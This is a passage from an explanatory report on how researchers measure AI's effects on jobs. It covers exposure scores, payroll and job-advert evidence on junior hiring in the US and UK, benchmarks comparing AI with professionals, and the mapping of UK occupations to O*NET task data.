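A more important limitation for recording the division of work is that respondents report only whether AI helps with tasks they do. If an employer hands a task over to software completely, workers will stop ticking it, and it will disappear from the adoption rate instead of raising it. The survey can measure augmentation reasonably well, but it can't distinguish a completely automated task from one that nobody had ever done.

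### How well exposure scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared their AI adoption rates with several exposure scores. The figures below are the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains. Alpha gives no credit to tasks that need added software, beta gives half credit, and zeta gives full credit.

| Score | Across occupations | Across intermediate work activities |
|---|---|---|
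| Alpha | 5% | 7% |
| Beta | 40% | 34% |
| Zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues' ability index | 53% | – |
| Webb's patent measure | 23% | – |
| A 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning | Under 1% | – |

Alpha does surprisingly badly, given that it was meant to describe what people could do immediately with a chatbot. Zeta depended on software that didn't exist in 2023, much of which now does. Felten's index does slightly better than either, even though it measures abilities and predates ChatGPT. Several of these scores are therefore useful for broad comparisons between occupations.

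Exposure scores are much less useful for predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. Zeta and Felten's index each explain only 8% to 9% of the variation between workers. A worker's exact occupation explains 18%, the most any occupation score could explain here.

The largest errors tend to be for clerical jobs, where the scores overestimate AI use. Zeta scores predict that 54% of receptionists use AI, but only 8% do. The gap is 44 percentage points for medical secretaries and 31 points for customer service representatives. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have less technical training and less reason to experiment, and that rules on confidential data may stop them from using AI. Their employers may also have bought systems that answer calls without involving them, which this survey would miss.

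By contrast, construction equipment operators reported using AI more than predicted (61% against 20%). The researchers point to these workers' freedom to organise their own work, but small samples and careless answers seem at least as likely to explain the gap. With 20 respondents, the margin of error on 61% would be about 21 points either way. The comparison also picks out the largest gaps from a long list, and those are the most likely to be exaggerated by chance.

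People who do the same task differ a lot in whether they use AI for it, because some workers use AI for more of their tasks than others do. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13%, but accounting for which individual is doing the task raises it to 44%.

Bick and colleagues think learning explains part of this, because someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task can apply that knowledge to the next. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks, other things being equal. That could also be because keener people started earlier, so the researchers looked at workers whose other tasks happen to be ones where AI is popular. A 10-point rise in AI use on those other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the remaining task. This is better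 evidence, although people who like AI may still choose jobs with more AI-friendly tasks. If learning is part of the explanation, adoption will keep spreading within occupations even if the models stop improving.

### Young workers in American payroll data

None of this shows whether AI has changed anyone's chances of getting a job. The most closely watched evidence on that is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP's payroll records. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by beta and tracks employment in each group by age.

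Overall employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The researchers therefore see no sign of widespread job losses.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had also grown by 10% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has widened. Older workers show no comparable gap.

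Most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers in these occupations have not left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than others. Pay has barely diverged, although the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares.

The researchers also used Anthropic's labels to separate automation from augmentation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a small positive one among workers over 40. The task model would predict this pattern if AI replaces the simpler work that juniors do and helps experienced staff with the rest. But the labels come from Claude's logs, so they have all the problems of matching chats to occupations. Bick and colleagues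 list this research among the studies affected.

### Interest rates and other shocks

All these comparisons assume that, without AI, employment in more and less exposed occupations would have moved in parallel. Any other shock that hits one group harder will affect the result:

observed gap = difference in AI's effects + difference in the effects of everything else

Suppose AI has no effect on jobs, but higher borrowing costs stop technology firms from expanding, which cuts employment in exposed occupations by 5%. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations then shows a 5-point fall that looks like an effect of AI. Now suppose AI does cut employment in exposed occupations by 5%, while a construction slump cuts it in less exposed ones by 8%. Exposed occupations then do 3 points better than the rest, and AI appears to have created jobs.

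This problem is serious because American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many had moved to remote work, which may make juniors more expensive to train.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations using firms with records back to 2018. At these firms, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap at 18 points. Construction is among the jobs most sensitive to rates and has low AI exposure, so rates may well have hurt the least exposed group more. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Removing technology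 firms and computing jobs made little difference, and adjusting for remote work still left a gap of 15 to 17 points.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made the most difference, halving the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is not statistically significant. Nobody knows whether the estimate is better with or without the education adjustment. The pandemic may have damaged young graduates' skills, in which case the adjustment removes a difference that AI did not cause. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

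Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed at the start of the pandemic, then fell by 30. About 13 points of that fall had returned relative employment to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. A correction for pandemic hiring should have stopped at the old level, so the further fall is evidence for AI or some other lasting change.

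More basically, the pattern may not hold outside ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap was not statistically significant. The two sources gave similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Their results differed most in education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference. The fall in junior hiring looks real in white-collar industries, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

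### Adverts and employment in the UK

British studies of hiring found similar results. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London analysed millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, comparing firms by how exposed their staff were to AI. After ChatGPT's release, highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, PoliticsHome reports. They also became 16 percentage points less likely to post a new vacancy, according to *Generative AI* (2026), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground. The article also cites a study by Henseke and colleagues, which found that adverts in exposed occupations were 5.5% lower by mid-2025 than earlier trends implied.

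Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later examined hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, such as basic administration. But equally exposed jobs could have very different outcomes, depending on which of their tasks AI could do. Autor and Thompson reached a similar conclusion about how earlier computers affected the two kinds of clerk.

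In *Canaries in the column?*, another article on the Bank's staff blog, Schlicht (2026) sorted 26 British occupation groups by a composite exposure score. Online adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. Customer service adverts fell by 23%. Across industries, however, exposure and vacancies had no visible relationship. Schlicht attributes this to the mix of occupations within industries, since a professional services firm may employ both accountants and cleaners.

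That explanation is plausible, but a sector shock would also show up most easily in an industry comparison. Total UK vacancies have nearly halved since their peak in 2022. Schlicht lists pandemic over-hiring, energy prices, a higher minimum wage, employers' National Insurance and remote work among the possible reasons, and concludes that it is too early to attribute the fall to AI with confidence. With only 26 groups, it is hard to adjust for all of these at once.

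However, *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio's article for the research group British Progress, found that employment grew faster in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch. It used the ONS's Annual Population Survey up to March 2026. Employment in an occupation more exposed than 90% of others grew between 1.7% and 6.1% faster than in one more exposed than only 10%, depending on the exposure measure. Employment of programmers and software developers was below its 2023 peak but still above its trend from 2004 to 2019.

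Serôdio does not credit AI with this growth, because exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. Employment in the least exposed occupations is also 2% to 4% below its 2021 level, and almost all of the fall is in physical work such as building, warehousing and operating machinery. Detailed planning approvals in England have fallen by about 37% since 2019, and London housing starts fell from 21,700 in 2022–23 to 4,200 two years later. Builders are putting up fewer homes, so fewer bricklayers have work, which makes office employment look strong by comparison.

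Job adverts can fall in an occupation while employment rises. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and each year employers hire 15,000 people and 13,000 leave, so it grows by 2,000. If hiring then drops by a fifth to 12,000, but only 10,000 people leave because other jobs are scarce, the occupation still grows by 2,000, even though people trying to enter it have 3,000 fewer openings. Adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring, though, because AI makes them easier to write and employers may post some with little intention of hiring.

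### Comparing people and firms that use AI

Researchers can avoid exposure scores by comparing people or firms that use AI with those that don't. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. They found effects smaller than 1%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who contrast this with falling demand for novices in the US. The American gap has widened since their September 2025 review. The average effect could also be small even if the effect on new entrants is larger, because they make up a small part of the workforce. In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of employees.

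Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has a different problem, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Serôdio cites a study by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs, which matched AI spending at 21,600 American firms to workforce records. The heaviest spenders increased headcount by about 10% relative to firms that had not adopted AI. AI may have helped them grow, but firms that are already growing have more money and more reason to buy new software.

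Interviews can show what managers think they are doing. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, a November 2026 study that shares its title with Microsoft's, draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. These accounts come from one AI company and its customers, so they can't represent employers in general, but they fit the payroll data, which show a change in who gets hired.

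## How people and AI are compared on the same tasks

Researchers can test whether AI does work as well as people by giving both the same tasks and comparing the results. Records of AI use don't show how well the AI did compared with a person. The best recent scores range from 41% to 85%, depending on the test. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defines a task and judges success.

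### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a lettings agency wants to know whether AI can write property descriptions as well as its administrator does. Both need the same instructions and materials, such as floor plans and photographs, and both must deliver the same product, such as 150 words ready to publish. Another lettings administrator should judge the two versions without knowing who wrote which, because people may mark work differently if they know a machine produced it. The agency also needs to record how long each version took to write, how long it took to check and what it cost.

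This test compares AI alone with a person alone, which is the right comparison if the agency is considering automating the task. If the administrator would use AI as an assistant, the agency should compare a person with AI to a person without it. One result doesn't predict the other, because an administrator might correct the AI's mistakes or might trust it too much and publish them.

The time spent on checking often decides whether AI is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person H hours. With AI, the person spends r hours checking the AI's version, which is good enough with probability p. If it isn't, the person does the task from scratch. Ignoring the AI's own running time, the expected time is:

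r + (1 − p) × H

AI therefore saves time only if p is greater than r/H. If an email takes six minutes to write and two minutes to check, AI has to get more than a third of emails right. If checking takes five minutes, AI has to get more than 83% right. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every bad email, so it doesn't count the problems caused by any that are missed.

### AI against professionals

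In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI with professionals in 44 American occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wage bills in each sector. A language model labeled each O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

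Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation, and matched them to O\*NET's tasks. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. People in the same occupation ranked AI and professional versions of the work, without labels showing which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gave scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

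These scores count ties as successes, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there are any ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. The research group Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. The same AI would score only 40% on that measure, so readers need both figures to see whether a model wins more often than it loses. An equally good AI would have to tie about 70% of comparisons to match GPT-5.5's score, so GPT-5.5 probably did better than the professionals on these tasks.

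The test wasn't perfectly blind because, for example, OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders also agreed only 71% of the time. The 220 tasks have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. But the models might have scored higher with better instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and its page layouts, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

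Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the savings if a professional checks the AI's version, has it try again if necessary, and does the task unaided if that fails. They calculated that AI could save time and money this way, but they didn't time people doing it. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the time needed, if the win-or-tie rate is treated as the chance that the AI's version is usable. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, the expected time is 4.7 hours at a rate of 47.6% and 2.1 hours at 84.9%.

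Comparisons between people and the newest models are harder to find. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models on the same tasks, but only against each other, not against people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model.

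*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied work. Its 240 projects are mostly paid work that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators then decide whether its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

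In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two months before Fable 5.2.

In October 2025, the best AI scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Neither score alone was enough to estimate how much computer-based work AI could do. GDPval's tasks were shorter and included more writing and office documents, which suited the models of the time.

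Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also know which version is the freelancer's, so its comparisons are less blind than GDPval's. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement is a more useful check now that AI succeeds on a larger share of projects.

The index excludes projects that involve physical work or dealing with other people, and some work that is hard to evaluate online, such as back-end software development. It uses the job categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, because the researchers found that O\*NET's categories suited freelance work less well. The scores therefore can't be matched directly to O\*NET tasks.

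A $200 project and a $10,000 project count equally towards the 41.3%. To allow for this, the researchers also calculate how much clients' total bill would fall if they used AI wherever it succeeded and was cheaper. Suppose there are nine projects at $200 and one at $10,000, and AI completes four of the small ones for $10 each. Its success rate is 40%, but the bill falls by only 6%, from $11,800 to $11,040. The calculation overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of checking the work and of failed attempts.

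### Asking workers to grade AI's answers

Collecting professionals' own work is expensive, which limits how many tasks a study can cover. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered thousands by asking workers to grade AI's answers without a human version beside them. The study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took four steps:

1. GPT-4 went through 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
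2. GPT-5 wrote six short, self-contained examples of each task. It could not produce enough good ones for 232 tasks, which left 11,536.
3. Language models answered the examples in no more than 700 words.
4. Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated five models' answers from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

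The results so far include 60,845 ratings of 41 models, on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models achieved this 60% of the time. They did at least as well as an average worker 49.7% of the time, and better 27% of the time.

These averages include weak models as well as strong ones. On examples that would take a person about an hour and a half, the best models gave acceptable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the best models would reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because progress may slow. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, so the results can't show whether progress has slowed or sped up since.

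The study's main claim is that AI is improving gradually across most text-based work, instead of suddenly becoming able to do long tasks. Its evidence is that success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. If a task would take a person ten times as long, the success rate drops from 60% to about 53%. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues, which covered software and research tasks, found a decline four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60% to 34%.

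The times are less reliable than the ratings. Workers estimated them, mostly after reading the AI's answers. A tenth of the ratings are for examples that supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, which is hard to believe when the brief is 150 words and the answer is at most 700. Some workers may have given the time for the whole task as they know it from their job. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from the earlier study, which they consider implausible. An error that large seems less implausible if workers were estimating the time for something much larger than the example.

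The 60% is also hard to interpret because the raters saw no human answers. Raters compared each answer with what they imagined an average worker would produce. If the researchers had mixed in answers from experienced workers, the same raters might have accepted 95% of them, or only 70%.

### People working with AI

The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes an experiment on people who use AI as an assistant. The institute, a government body, designed it with the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. For each of O\*NET's four main groups of generalized work activities, the two organisations chose the activity that appears in the most occupations and wrote a task for it that required no specialist knowledge.

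The researchers randomly assigned 500 people to work either with a language model from early 2025 or without one. They measured the quality of each person's work, the time taken, and the quality points per minute. A dash in the table means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Activity | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
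| Drafting and specifying technical devices and equipment | +23% | – | – |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | – | – | – |
| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | – | −42% | +102% |
| All four | +25% | – | +61% |

AI helped people do better work on two tasks and faster work on another. It made no clear difference to planning, where participants had to propose a strategy rather than answer questions with definite answers. Measuring only time would have missed the improvement on the first two tasks.

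Points per minute is a weaker measure. It gives the same score to a poor answer written in five minutes and one twice as good written in ten, although a lettings agency would rather have one good tenancy agreement than two bad ones.

AI graders marked all the work, and people marked some of it as a check. The institute reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.92 for three tasks but 0.69 for planning, so noisier marking may partly explain why no effect appeared there. The samples were also small, with about 62 people in each group if each participant did one task.

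The AI Security Institute notes that the four activities occur in all 412 British unit groups, which suggests that many workers could benefit. But an activity can occur in every occupation and still take up only an hour a week in most of them, and the institute says it can't tell whether the gains would be substantial for whole occupations. It plans to test AI agents on the same tasks with little human help, which would add the missing comparison with AI alone.

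None of the four studies observed all three ways of doing the work.

| Study | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Who judged the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Calculated only | People in the occupation, mostly blind |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Trained evaluators and subject experts, not blind |
| Mertens and colleagues | Yes | No | No | People with experience of the occupation, not told about AI |
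| AI Security Institute | No | Yes | Yes | AI graders, with some human checks |

### What workers want AI to do

Workers may not want to hand a task over to AI, even if AI can do it well. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents WORKBank, a database covering 844 O\*NET tasks in 104 occupations. In it, 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to do their tasks for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), and 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could do so. The two ratings place each task in one of four zones.

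| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | Green light | Research and development opportunity |
| **Workers don't want it** | Red light | Low priority |

A lettings administrator might be glad to have software match the rent payments but prefer to keep writing the property descriptions. If AI could do both, matching payments would be in the green zone and writing descriptions in the red zone.

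Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of tasks, meaning that their average rating was above 3. Their most common reason was that it would free time for more valuable work. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in the winter of 2024–25. This suggests that chat logs are a poor guide to where workers would welcome AI, though the share may also be low because some of these occupations employ few people.

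Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between humans and AI "would be needed" to do each task effectively, on a scale from H1 (AI does everything) to H5 (AI can't function without continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was workers' most common answer in 45.2% of occupations. The researchers describe this as the level workers desire, but because the question asked what was needed, the answers partly reflect what workers believed AI could do.

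The experts' ratings are also opinions, since nobody tested AI on the tasks. The experts' agreement on how far AI could automate a task (alpha = 0.54) was well below the agreement between graders in the British experiment. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, and many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left since then.

### From a benchmark task to a task statement

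A benchmark task is one request with a definite end, while an O\*NET task statement covers every occasion on which anyone in the occupation does that kind of work. To make this difference visible, *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every benchmark should report the work activity it represents, the setting of the test, and the product it scores. The setting includes the materials and tools available, what the AI may decide for itself, and the stages of the work at which it starts and stops.

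To give benchmarks a common vocabulary, the researchers sorted 12,464 O\*NET statements about knowledge work into 18 activities, such as inspection, advising and record-keeping. They classified a GDPval task, creating a tool to assess the risks posed by applicants for federal grants, mainly as inspection and design. The request specifies the role, the materials and the form of the product. Graders compare the finished tool with an expert's, but nobody uses it to review a real application. If graders prefer the AI's tool, that shows AI can produce this kind of document from a full brief, but not that it can administer grants.

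The same approach works for the lettings administrator's task of checking properties for damage. A benchmark task might be to write a report using 30 photographs and the inventory from the start of the tenancy.

| | In the benchmark | In the job |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Inspection | Inspection, record-keeping and dealing with the tenant |
| Setting | Someone has already taken clear photographs of everything relevant | The administrator decides where to look, moves the sofa and notices the smell of damp |
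| Product | A written report | A report that the agency can defend if the tenant disputes a deduction from the deposit |

An AI that succeeded on 95% of these benchmark tasks could write good damage reports from good photographs, but somebody would still have to visit the property.

The descriptions of the setting and product are probably more useful than the activity labels. The 18 activities are even broader than O\*NET's 41 generalized ones, so two benchmarks that both test "analysis" may have little else in common. One benchmark task can also involve several activities, and which of them the score reflects is a matter of judgement. Hua and colleagues describe their list as a starting point that others can revise.

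### Why a success rate is not a share of the work

In the MIT study, AI had its highest success rate in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, compared with 55.6% in computing and mathematical occupations. This doesn't mean AI can do more of a mechanic's work than a programmer's, because the study excluded purely physical tasks. The 69% covers only the part of a mechanic's job that involves text.

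Multiplying the overall success rate (60%) by the share of O\*NET tasks that passed the first screening (62.6%) gives about 38%, but this doesn't solve the problem because it treats all tasks as taking equal time. It also treats success on an example as success on the whole task. A task could pass the screening if AI might save just 10% of the time, and the example might include only the part that involves writing.

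The next table shows how much a success rate can differ from a share of working time. It uses the lettings administrator's time shares from earlier, with invented success rates for the three desk tasks. Checking time is a percentage of the time the task takes without AI, and the administrator redoes any failed work from scratch.

| Task | Share of time | AI's success rate | Share of week AI completes | Checking time | Share of week saved |
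|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property descriptions | 10% | 90% | 9% | 20% | 7% |
| Answer routine email enquiries | 10% | 80% | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| Match rent payments to tenants' accounts | 20% | 40% | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| Show people round properties | 30% | Not tested | 0% | – | 0% |
| Check properties for damage | 30% | Not tested | 0% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 70% on average | 25% | | 15% |

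AI would have a 70% success rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of examples from the three desk tasks. But it would complete only 25% of the week's work, and the administrator would save only 15% of the week after checking everything. The 25% would be too low if AI could help with the untested tasks, for instance by writing up the damage checks. It would be too high if the benchmark's examples were easier than the real work, as they might be if every test email contained all the facts needed for a reply.

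GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If AI succeeded on four of them, and they were a random sample of the occupation's work, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. With all 30 tasks and the same 80% success rate, the range would be 61% to 92%. But the tasks are not a random sample, because professionals wrote them to fit a format that excludes confidential personal data, specialist software and conversations with other people. Even a much larger set in this format would leave out much of the job.

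## Task data for UK occupations

Most of the exposure scores described so far use American task lists. The UK has no task survey on O\*NET's scale, so analysts who study British occupations borrow O\*NET's data, survey a sample of British workers, or compile task lists from text such as careers guides and job adverts. Only O\*NET's data include ratings of how often people do each task, and those ratings come from Americans.

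### Borrowing O\*NET's data

To use O\*NET for British jobs, analysts need a crosswalk between its 1,016 occupations and the UK's 412 unit groups. *Developing occupational skills profiles for the UK*, an early feasibility study for the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, matched American and British occupations in detail and used O\*NET to describe the skills in each British occupation. A Gatsby Foundation workshop also discussed a UK version of O\*NET. The Skills and Productivity Board's *Review of skills taxonomies* (2022) considered alternatives but concentrated on O\*NET.

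Day, Dickerson and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping UK SOC2020 to O\*NET*, describe how they built the current crosswalk:

1. They compared the names of the British and American occupations by hand.
2. A program called CASCOT compared about 30,000 British job titles with 55,000 American ones and suggested O\*NET occupations for each unit group. An expert coder made the final choice.
3. This left 64 unit groups without a suitable match. For these, the team worked in the other direction, starting from the O\*NET occupations.
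4. There were 22 unit groups whose only matches were O\*NET occupations without data. The coder replaced these matches with the next closest occupations that had data, after comparing descriptions, tasks and educational requirements. If nothing was close, the coder considered the matches of other unit groups with the same first three digits.

The data for those 22 groups therefore come from a second-best match. Where the coder used a neighbouring group's match, the two British occupations will look alike in the data even if their work differs.

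In the finished crosswalk, 168 unit groups match one O\*NET occupation, 102 match two and the other 142 match at least three. The most for any group is 38. The average is 2.81, which implies about 1,158 links. That is more than the number of O\*NET occupations, so some O\*NET occupations must supply data for more than one British unit group.

When a unit group has several matches, the analyst has to combine their scores:

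E = Σ_j (v_j × E_j)

E_j is the exposure score of matched occupation j, and v_j is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the invented lettings administrators match American property managers, rental clerks and office clerks, whose scores are 40%, 55% and 70%. With equal weights, the administrators score 55%. If 80% of them do work like a property manager's, 10% like a rental clerk's and 10% like an office clerk's, the score should be 44.5%.

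Nobody counts British workers by American occupation, so the right weights are unknown. American employment figures could be used instead, but they reflect the American mix of jobs. O\*NET also splits some official occupations into narrower ones, which those figures don't cover.

Researchers can use the crosswalk for free. According to the National Foundation for Educational Research's page *UK SOC2020 to O\*NET2019 Systematic Mapping*, the foundation's project used the crosswalk to profile 161 skills, knowledge areas, activities and abilities in each unit group. The project also tracked how these had changed since 2010 and projected them to 2035. Any change within an occupation that comes from O\*NET reflects a change in American work or in how O\*NET measures it.

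### Whether the jobs are the same in both countries

Anyone who uses the crosswalk assumes that British and American workers in matched occupations do the same things. This is probably close to true for roofers, but less likely where law and custom shape the job. An American lawyer may do work that a solicitor and a barrister would divide between them in England. An English lettings administrator has to register tenants' deposits with an approved protection scheme, a task that would not belong on an American task list.

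A direct test would have workers in both countries rate the same tasks. The available evidence is less direct. *The UK Standard Skills Classification* (2026) reports that 78% of the tasks in the new British database it describes, the SSC, were matched to O\*NET tasks. But O\*NET was one of the SSC's sources, so a large overlap was inevitable. Some of the remaining 22% may also be tasks that Americans do but that are worded differently in O\*NET.

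Rankings of occupations seem to transfer fairly well between countries. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, since updated with data to 2026) builds an exposure index from British workers' answers about their jobs. Its ranking of occupations correlates at 0.76 with the human ratings of American tasks by Eloundou and colleagues. The paper also compares the British ranking with survey answers from 84,560 workers in 22 countries. Workers in types of job that ranked 50 percentile points higher in Britain ranked about 37 points higher on their own answers, after adjustment for education, literacy and numeracy. Some of this agreement may result from how the index is built, because it uses a worker's occupation as well as their answers.

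British and American workers differ more in how they use AI. Henseke and colleagues cite a survey by Bick and colleagues in which 36% of British workers and 43% of American workers used generative AI at work by early 2026. American task data are therefore reasonable for comparing British occupations with each other, such as accountants with roofers, but are a poor way to find out how AI is changing an accountant's job in Britain.

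### Asking British workers

The Skills and Employment Survey has questioned representative samples of people in paid work in Britain roughly every five years since the mid-1980s. In 2023–24, it collected complete task data from 5,784 workers. They rated the importance of up to 44 activities in their jobs, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, on a five-point scale from "essential" to "not at all important".

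Henseke and colleagues used these answers to build GAISI, their index of exposure to generative AI. Nine language models from three companies first rated each of the 44 activities in each of 25 broad occupational groups. The rubric resembles Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, but an activity counts as exposed if AI would cut the time it takes by at least 25%, instead of at least 50%. The models also gave a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. An activity's score is the probability of direct exposure plus half the probability that AI would need added software or image tools.

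Each worker then gets a score:

G_i = Σ_k (I_ik × s_ok) / Σ_k I_ik

I_ik is the importance of activity k to worker i, from 0 to 1, and s_ok is the score of activity k in the worker's occupational group o. The table applies this to two invented lettings administrators, with three activities instead of 44.

| Activity | Activity's score | Importance to desk-based administrator | Importance to administrator who visits properties |
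|---|---|---|---|
| Writing long documents | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dealing with people | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Physical stamina | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worker's score | | 0.60 | 0.34 |

O\*NET's published averages would give both administrators the same score. The survey can distinguish between them, but it measures how important a task is, which may be very different from how much time it takes. For example, dealing with a gas leak is essential to a lettings administrator's job but might take an hour a year.

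The models gave broadly similar rankings of which jobs are more exposed, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings of activities. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. With one model, raising the required time saving from 25% to 50% cut the share from 29% to 4% but barely changed the ranking. A claim that a certain percentage of British jobs are "highly exposed" therefore means little without the model and the threshold, which is why Henseke and colleagues use percentile ranks.

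Using nine models also makes the ranking more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.75 for a single model and 0.96 for the average of all nine. Running the same model again made little difference, but two versions of Google's model could disagree as much as models from different companies. Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

Managers, professionals and technicians in the highest skill group were at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, compared with the 14th for operatives, elementary workers and customer service staff. Workers in more exposed jobs also reported more AI use. The share of all workers who used AI software rose from 18% to 25% between late 2023 and the first half of 2024. Henseke and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the share rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth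 of jobs and did not rise in the least exposed fifth.

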